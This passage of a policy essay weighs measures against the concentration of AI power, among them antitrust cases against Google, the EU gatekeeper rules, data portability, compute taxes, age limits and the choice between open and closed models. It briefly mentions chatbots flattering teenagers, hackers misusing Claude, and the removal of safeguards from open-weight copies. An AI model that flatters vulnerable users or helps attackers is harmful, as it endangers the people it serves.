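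Still, the social media record is consistent enough to support a prediction about AI companies whose revenue depends on attention. Their staff will probably discover some of the harm first, their managers will hesitate if the remedy would drive away users, and the companies will act sooner if the evidence becomes public. This prediction is strongest for Meta and weakest for a company that sells mostly to businesses.

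The record offers much less support for the fear that AI companies' power will become entrenched. Social networks had stronger network effects than chatbots have, and more than a decade to benefit from them. Yet Facebook lost much of teenagers' attention to TikTok, a newcomer with a rich parent company, and Meta eventually accepted terms from nearly every state. A sceptic could reasonably cite this as evidence that dominance in technology does not last.

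The social media record is also a poor guide to whether AI could make a company permanently dominant. The argument that it could depends on AI doing the work of a company's researchers, replacing the civil servants who regulate it, and making workers unnecessary to the economy. Neither Instagram nor any other social media platform could do these things.

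## Measures to limit corporate power, and what they would cost

Most measures to limit corporate power in AI address only one premise of the argument. Forcing Google to sell its browser would not stop a chatbot from flattering teenagers, and an age limit would not change who owns the chips. Each measure also has drawbacks, such as weaker privacy or higher costs for small firms, and some would spread dangerous technology as they spread power.

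### Suing monopolists

Competition law attacks the premise that a few companies control frontier AI. A court can order a monopolist to stop shutting out rivals, to share what it gained by doing so, or to sell part of its business. Judge Amit Mehta had to choose among such remedies after ruling that Google had an illegal monopoly in search. He announced his choices in September 2025:

| Possible remedy | Decision |
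|---|---|
| Sale of the Chrome browser | Refused |
| Possible later sale of Android | Refused |
| Ban on paying Apple and others to feature Google's products | Refused |
| Screens that ask people to pick a search engine | Refused |
| Ban on exclusive contracts | Ordered, for the Gemini app as well as Search |
| Sharing search data with competitors | Ordered, but for less data than the government wanted |
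| Supplying competitors with search results and advertisements | Ordered, mostly on ordinary commercial terms |

In his opinion for the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". No witness at the 2023 trial had called chatbots a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Mehta included Gemini in the ban on exclusive contracts so that Google could not extend its dominance of search into AI. But he also cited competition from AI as a reason to let Google keep paying for default placement, according to *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026).

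Brennan (2025), in *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI*, draws the opposite lesson from the rise of chatbots, arguing that Google is exceptionally well placed to use its search monopoly to dominate AI. Soon after the final judgment, Apple agreed to build Gemini into Siri in a deal worth billions of dollars. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, treats the deal as a sign of Google's growing lead, though a Google competitor helped fund the research behind the article. Apple may simply have thought Gemini was the best model available.

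The data sharing has been slow to start, and the judgment lasts only six years. In May 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) put the earliest date for competitors to receive data at late fall 2026 or early winter 2027. A committee of experts first had to hire staff, set privacy safeguards and decide how to vet applicants.

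The data may not help competitors much even once they have it. In research on Bing by Allcott and colleagues, extra data improved search results only slightly, but many people who were paid to switch their default kept the new one. A ban on Google's payments, which Mehta refused to impose, might therefore have done more than the data sharing he ordered. He refused because losing the payments could cripple some of the companies that receive them, such as small browser makers, though Apple, which received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, would survive.

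Both sides have appealed. The states that joined the case want the payments banned. They argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

American enforcers have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a big technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. In the latest, in September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to make Google sell parts of its advertising business, even though she had found that it coerced publishers. Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government, thinks the judges in both Google cases left the company with the means it had used to break the law.

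The FTC's loss against Meta in November 2025, which it has appealed, shows the risk of waiting to challenge a purchase. The agency sued over the purchase of Instagram eight years after it happened. It then had to prove that Meta still held a monopoly, and by that time TikTok had become a strong rival. AI companies overtake each other within months, so a case that takes five years may concern a market that no longer exists. Blocking a purchase before it happens is faster, but officials must then guess which small company would become a serious competitor.

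### Rules for gatekeepers

The European Union's Digital Markets Act is meant to avoid this delay by setting duties in advance. Once the European Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for a service, the company must follow a list of rules or face fines of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The Commission does not first have to prove that the company broke competition law.

On 8 December 2026, the European Commission designated its first cloud services, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. A service normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and if its owner is large enough. Cloud services had not been designated before because they sell mainly to companies, which makes individual users hard to count, so the Commission used its power to investigate services below the thresholds. In June, the Commission's *Commission reaches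 preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cited high switching costs and the growing importance of AI tools to customers choosing a cloud.

Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply with the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). They will have to let customers move their data continuously to another cloud and switch between software services within the same one. An AI developer that rents from Amazon could then bargain harder, because it could leave more easily. But Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, points out that few of the law's other rules suit clouds, since legislators mostly had consumer services in mind. The Commission is still investigating whether the law can deal with unfair practices in the cloud market.

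*EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon says it will challenge the decision in court. Amazon had argued that the regulatory burden could make Europe less competitive. Microsoft complained that the Commission had overlooked Google Cloud. That objection is reasonable, because Google has been gaining market share while Amazon has been losing it. Rules that bind only the two largest firms could help the third-largest more than any newcomer.

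In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) set out two binding decisions on Google. From July 2027, people with Android phones will be able to use their voice to call up a rival AI assistant and have it act inside their apps, for example to book a taxi. From January 2027, Google must share anonymised search data with other search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search.

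Google had already been required to share search data since March 2024. PPC Land reports that Google's method of protecting privacy removed almost every rare search, which left competitors with little they could use. Rare searches, such as those for an obscure spare part, are valuable because only a huge search engine sees many of them, whereas any search engine can learn what people want when they type "weather". They are also the most likely to identify someone. Google has appealed, and Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports that Google argues the order lacks adequate safeguards and users' consent.

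### Letting people take their data with them

Data portability weakens the premise about user profiles by making it easier for users to leave. The mobile phone market offers good evidence that it can work. Until November 2003, most Americans who changed mobile companies lost their phone number. The economist Minjung Park found that after regulators made numbers portable, prices fell by about 7% on plans for heavy users, 5% on medium plans and 1% on the smallest. Even customers who didn't switch could benefit, because their company had to work harder to keep them.

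An assistant's memory is harder to move between companies than a phone number, because the companies must agree on a format and a new assistant may not be able to use notes written for the old one. Voluntary import tools already exist, but only a legal duty would stop a company from blocking them once it had the most users to lose.

Portability can also expose information about people who never agreed to share it. Facebook once let outside apps collect information about their users' friends, which is how Cambridge Analytica got data on people who had never used the app. An assistant's memory may hold a friend's medical news or a colleague's salary. A safe rule would let users export their own preferences freely but limit what they could export about others, which would make the copy less useful.

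### Publicly owned AI

A government can also weaken concentration by building an alternative. Switzerland did this with Apertus, a language model that its two federal technology universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. The training data included text in more than 1,000 languages. The institutions published the model's parameters, its code and the details of its training data, so anyone can inspect how they made it and no company can withdraw it.

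Apertus is not a frontier model. The Swiss team trained it on up to 4,096 chips, each roughly as powerful as an Nvidia H100. OpenAI had more than 400 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. The Swiss team also relied on Nvidia for its chips, so a public model does not end a country's dependence on the most concentrated part of the supply chain.

Konwinski wants something larger, a research commons with public and philanthropic funding, frontier-scale computing and access to the best models. He concedes that its budget would still be smaller than those of the biggest companies, but hopes that limited resources would push its researchers towards methods the companies overlook. That is possible, though limited resources have more often led academics to leave for the companies.

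Public AI is more likely to provide scrutiny of AI companies than to win customers from them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that universities need enough computing power to test companies' claims without relying on those companies. A government could fund this for much less than it would cost to try to build the world's best model, but the effect on market shares would also be much smaller.

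### Taxes on computing

Some measures are meant to share the gains of the few companies that may dominate AI, rather than prevent their dominance. Schneier and Sanders propose a tax on AI computation. The tax is attractive because data centres are harder to hide than profits, which a multinational company can shift to a low-tax country.

However, a computing tax can burden start-ups more than leading developers. If a leading developer spends $10 billion a year on computing and makes a profit of $20 billion, a 5% tax on computing costs it $500 million, or 2.5% of its profit. If a start-up spends $1 billion and loses $200 million, the same tax costs it $50 million and increases its loss by 25%. A 2.5% tax on profits would raise the same $500 million from the leading developer and nothing from the start-up.

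The closest precedent is the digital services tax, which several countries charge on technology companies' revenue because their profits are hard to determine. Britain's 2% tax raised about £800 million in the 2024–25 financial year. But Google added a 2% fee to advertisements shown in Britain, and Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2%, so their customers bore much of the cost. Foreign governments may also object. Canada scrapped its tax in June 2025, just before the first payments were due, after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it.

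### Public ownership stakes

A government that owns shares in AI companies gains when they do, without having to define computing or track profits. In August 2025, the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion, mostly grants it had already promised. By the end of the year, the shares had risen more than 50%.

Alaska has gone further by paying its residents directly. Since the 1970s, it has saved part of its oil revenue in a fund that invests around the world, and in 2025 it paid each eligible resident $1,000.

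A similar AI dividend for all Americans would require the public to own an enormous stake in AI companies. If the public owned 10% of AI companies worth $5 trillion, and a fund paid out 4% of the stake's value each year, it would distribute $20 billion, or about $59 for each of 340 million people. Paying everyone $1,000 a year would take a stake worth $8.5 trillion. The dividend would be substantial only if AI made its owners far richer than they are now, which is also when people would need it most.

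The main objection to public shareholding is that a government that expects billions from OpenAI's success has less reason to fine it, enforce safety rules against it or help its competitors. A fund that holds small, non-voting stakes in many companies would reduce this conflict of interest, but it would give the public no say in how the companies behave.

### Collective bargaining over data

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that the people who produce information should negotiate together over its use in AI. They start from an old problem in economics, which is that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, however much it cost to produce. The gains then go to whoever can collect and process the most of it. In the extreme case, which they call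 a "capital singularity", one or very few actors would end up with the money, information and market power.

News sites can demand more from an AI company by bargaining together, because the company can easily replace one site but not all of them. If one site refused to supply it, the company might lose $1 million a year, so it would pay that site no more than that. A thousand sites negotiating separately could therefore get at most $1 billion between them. But if all thousand withdrew at once, the company might have no reliable news and lose $3 billion, so the group could demand up to that amount.

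Such a group may look like an illegal cartel, because its members are competitors who agree on terms. Vincent and colleagues therefore want governments to state which joint ventures competition law permits. They also want tools that estimate how much each source contributes to a model, so the members can divide the money.

News publishers have tried something similar, and their experience suggests that a group can bargain only if the company would be worse off without what the group offers. Australia passed a law in 2021 that pressed Google and Facebook to pay for news, and the companies signed deals reportedly worth about A$200 million a year. In 2024, Meta announced it would not renew its deals. When Canada passed a similar law, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there in August 2023, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year.

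AI companies may also have copied the information already, or could get it elsewhere. And if bargaining succeeds, the richest companies will be best able to pay. Licences that cost $3 billion a year would be a nuisance to Google but could keep a start-up out of the market.

### Transparency laws and company charters

Other measures regulate how companies behave, whatever their size. A transparency law makes it harder for them to discover a danger and not disclose it, as Meta did. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, to report serious safety incidents and to refrain from punishing employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, equal to about 40 minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion.

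The law mainly makes a company's promises enforceable, so a company can protect itself by promising less. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own published plan required. OpenAI disputed this. The accusation would have had much less force if the plan had not been legally binding.

The EU has imposed larger penalties for secrecy. In December 2025, the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million, partly for keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to public data. Disclosure helps only if somebody can act on it, and researchers can't check whether a platform is harming anyone without the data.

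A company can also bind itself through its charter. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and the board could not run the company without them, so Altman was back within five days.

Outside officials did better. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware objected to OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI dropped the plan and restructured on terms the attorneys general accepted. The nonprofit still appoints the directors of the business, and on safety and security questions those directors must consider the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

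Like Anthropic, OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, though, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to do so. Anthropic also has a trust whose members own no shares and can choose most of its directors, but a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change that arrangement. Charters therefore work best when someone outside the company, such as an attorney general, can enforce them.

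### Limits on political spending

Canada has banned companies and unions from donating to federal parties and candidates since 2007. The United States cannot easily do the same, because its Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the First Amendment protects companies' independent political spending. A lower court then applied the same reasoning to donations to super PACs.

In 2024, about three-quarters of Maine voters approved a $5,000 limit on donations to super PACs. A federal judge blocked the law in July 2025 on First Amendment grounds. A limit of that size would have prevented the $25 million donations that AI investors and executives made in 2026.

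Public financing raises fewer legal problems because it adds money without forbidding anything. New York City gives candidates who join its scheme $8 for every dollar of a resident's small donation, so a $50 gift becomes $450. In the 2025 Democratic primary for mayor, Zohran Mamdani used the scheme and beat Andrew Cuomo, whom a super PAC had supported with more than $20 million. One race cannot show that the scheme caused his win. Taxpayers also pay for candidates they dislike. Neither kind of reform would apply to lobbying.

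### Design duties and age limits

A design duty requires a company to build its product with children's interests in mind. Britain introduced one in 2020 through a code on children's data and gave companies a year to comply. Shortly before the deadline, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for users under 18, and TikTok stopped sending notifications to 13- to 15-year-olds after 9pm. Steve Wood, a former deputy information commissioner, counted 128 changes to protect children that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024, and found that they peaked in 2021. The timing suggests that the code had an effect, but a count of announcements does not measure how much the changes helped children.

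The main objection in the United States concerns free speech. Federal judges blocked California's version of the code in 2023 and again in 2025 because parts of it could lead companies to restrict lawful content.

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. A company that fails to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty.

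In January 2026, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, announced that the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many must have had more than one account. The figure shows that the companies could find many underage users when the law required it. But it doesn't measure how many children stayed off the platforms, since a child can open a new account with a false age or use an older sibling's. eSafety acknowledged that some underage accounts were still active.

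The effect on wellbeing will take longer to measure. eSafety has commissioned a study of more than 4,000 children and their families that will run for at least two years. The law applied to the whole country on the same day, so researchers have no comparison group of Australian children under 16 who kept legal access. They can compare children before and after the law, or children just under 16 with those just over 16, but the law may also have affected the older group by cutting their contact with younger friends.

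The effect could also be too small to detect. If leaving social media improves a teenager's mental health by 0.1 SD, and half of teenagers leave, the average improves by 0.05 SD, but a simple comparison of two groups of 2,000 has a margin of error of about 0.06 SD. Repeated surveys of the same children would narrow that margin, but a disappointing first result would not prove the law had failed.

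Age limits have drawbacks even if they work. Adults may have to prove their age with a face scan or an identity document, which gives companies more personal data. Isolated teenagers may lose contact with people who understand them. Children can still watch YouTube without an account, but then they lose the parental controls attached to one.

The age limit also doesn't cover AI chatbots, so a 14-year-old who loses access to Instagram can spend the evening talking to an AI companion instead. Since March 2026, separate Australian codes have required companies to prevent chatbots from having sexual conversations with children or encouraging them to harm themselves. Rules on design may suit chatbots better than an age limit, since children may need chatbots for homework.

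### Whether spreading AI is more dangerous

Several of these measures would let more people and organizations control powerful AI. Their most serious critics think this could be worse than leaving control with a few companies. A model that can help design a vaccine may also help someone design a virus, and a company can refuse to provide that help only while it controls the model. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

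An attack in 2025 illustrates the advantage of a developer keeping control of its model. In September, Anthropic discovered that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, were using Claude to help them try to break into about 30 organisations. Keeping the model closed did not prevent the attack, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. But Anthropic could see what was happening, close the accounts and warn the victims. The developer of an open-weight model could not have done any of this if the hackers had run copies on their own computers.

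Having more developers also makes it more likely that a model will be stolen. If each developer has a 2% chance of having its best model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one such theft is 2% with one developer, 9.6% with five (1 − 0.98⁵) and 33% with 20. Developers who fear being overtaken may also cut back on testing and security.

The same arithmetic works differently for abuse of power. If one company has the only advanced AI, and there is a 2% chance that its leaders would use it to dominate others, nobody could stop them if they tried. With five equal companies, it is more likely that at least one has such leaders, but the other four could resist. Having more developers therefore increases the risk of theft, because security depends on the weakest one, but makes domination less severe, provided that some developer is strong enough to resist and they don't all want the same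 thing.

A concentrated industry also has single points of failure. Microsoft's services failed around the world from 12 to 14 November 2026. Kirkwood recounts that the outage disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing. If most hospitals relied on one company's model, a hidden fault in it could affect them all at once.

Konwinski rejects the idea that secrecy makes AI safe. "Safety is error correction", he writes, pointing to medicine and aviation, where outsiders could challenge mistakes openly. His argument is convincing for accidents, since more researchers will find more faults, but less convincing for deliberate misuse. A published recipe for a virus helps attackers at once, while a vaccine takes months. He also objects that nobody gave the companies the right to make such decisions, which applies whether or not secrecy makes AI safer.

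The safety benefit of concentration depends partly on how long the concentration lasts. The best open-weight models have trailed the closed ones by about four months, so keeping a model closed mostly delays the spread of its abilities. Rivals can also train their own models on a closed model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

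Four months can still be valuable if software companies use them to repair the flaws that a new model can find. They are much less useful against biological weapons, because nobody can strengthen human immunity that fast. This suggests that governments could treat abilities separately, tightly restricting help with making viruses while leaving coding, translation and research assistance widely available. But one general model does all of these things, and people who run their own copy can remove restrictions.

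### Antitrust law and cooperation on safety

The conflict between competition and safety became a legal dispute in 2026. Competing companies may need to cooperate to slow down, because a developer that delays its model for three months of extra tests loses customers to the others. An agreement to wait would remove this reason to release early, but it would also let the companies keep selling older models at full price while spending less on new ones. Antitrust law exists to prevent this kind of harm.

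Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman said these discussions need not wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

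The subscribers face an obstacle because the law forbids agreements, and courts usually want evidence that competitors coordinated, not just that they said or did the same thing. If the companies did agree, however, good intentions would not be a defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' rule against competitive bidding, despite the engineers' argument that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that Congress, not the profession, had to decide whether safety mattered more than competition.

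Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). American antitrust agencies gave similar guidance in 2014, when they stated that companies could normally share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. New guidance could cover warnings about a dangerous AI ability or a new way around safeguards, which competitors can exchange without discussing prices or release dates.

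Antitrust guidance would not permit developers to agree to delay a release, and that is probably the right limit. A law that required every developer to complete the same tests before release would achieve the delay without letting the companies decide how long it lasts, and it would also bind developers that had refused to join. The companies can lobby for such a law together because American antitrust law protects joint appeals to the government.

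### Government control

A government could take charge of frontier AI itself, rather than choose between having a few companies or many develop it. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. A single public project could end racing among American companies and guard its models as closely as military secrets. Elected officials, unlike executives, would answer to voters for what the project did.

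The original Manhattan Project was not fully secure. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at its Los Alamos laboratory, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. A single project gives thieves fewer targets, but the remaining target is more valuable. It could also make a rival state race harder.

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson thought that merging Western AGI projects would clearly concentrate power, but that its effects on racing and security were uncertain. A merger would remove the checks that companies now place on one another and that the government places on them all. The officials in charge would have the most capable AI as well as the army and the police. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have been an internal matter, with no separate supplier able to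 refuse, and it might never have reached a court.

Governments have controlled a dangerous technology this closely before. From 1946, the US Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons while also promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. It played down the danger of fallout to people living near its Nevada test site. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate agency that had no role in promoting nuclear power.
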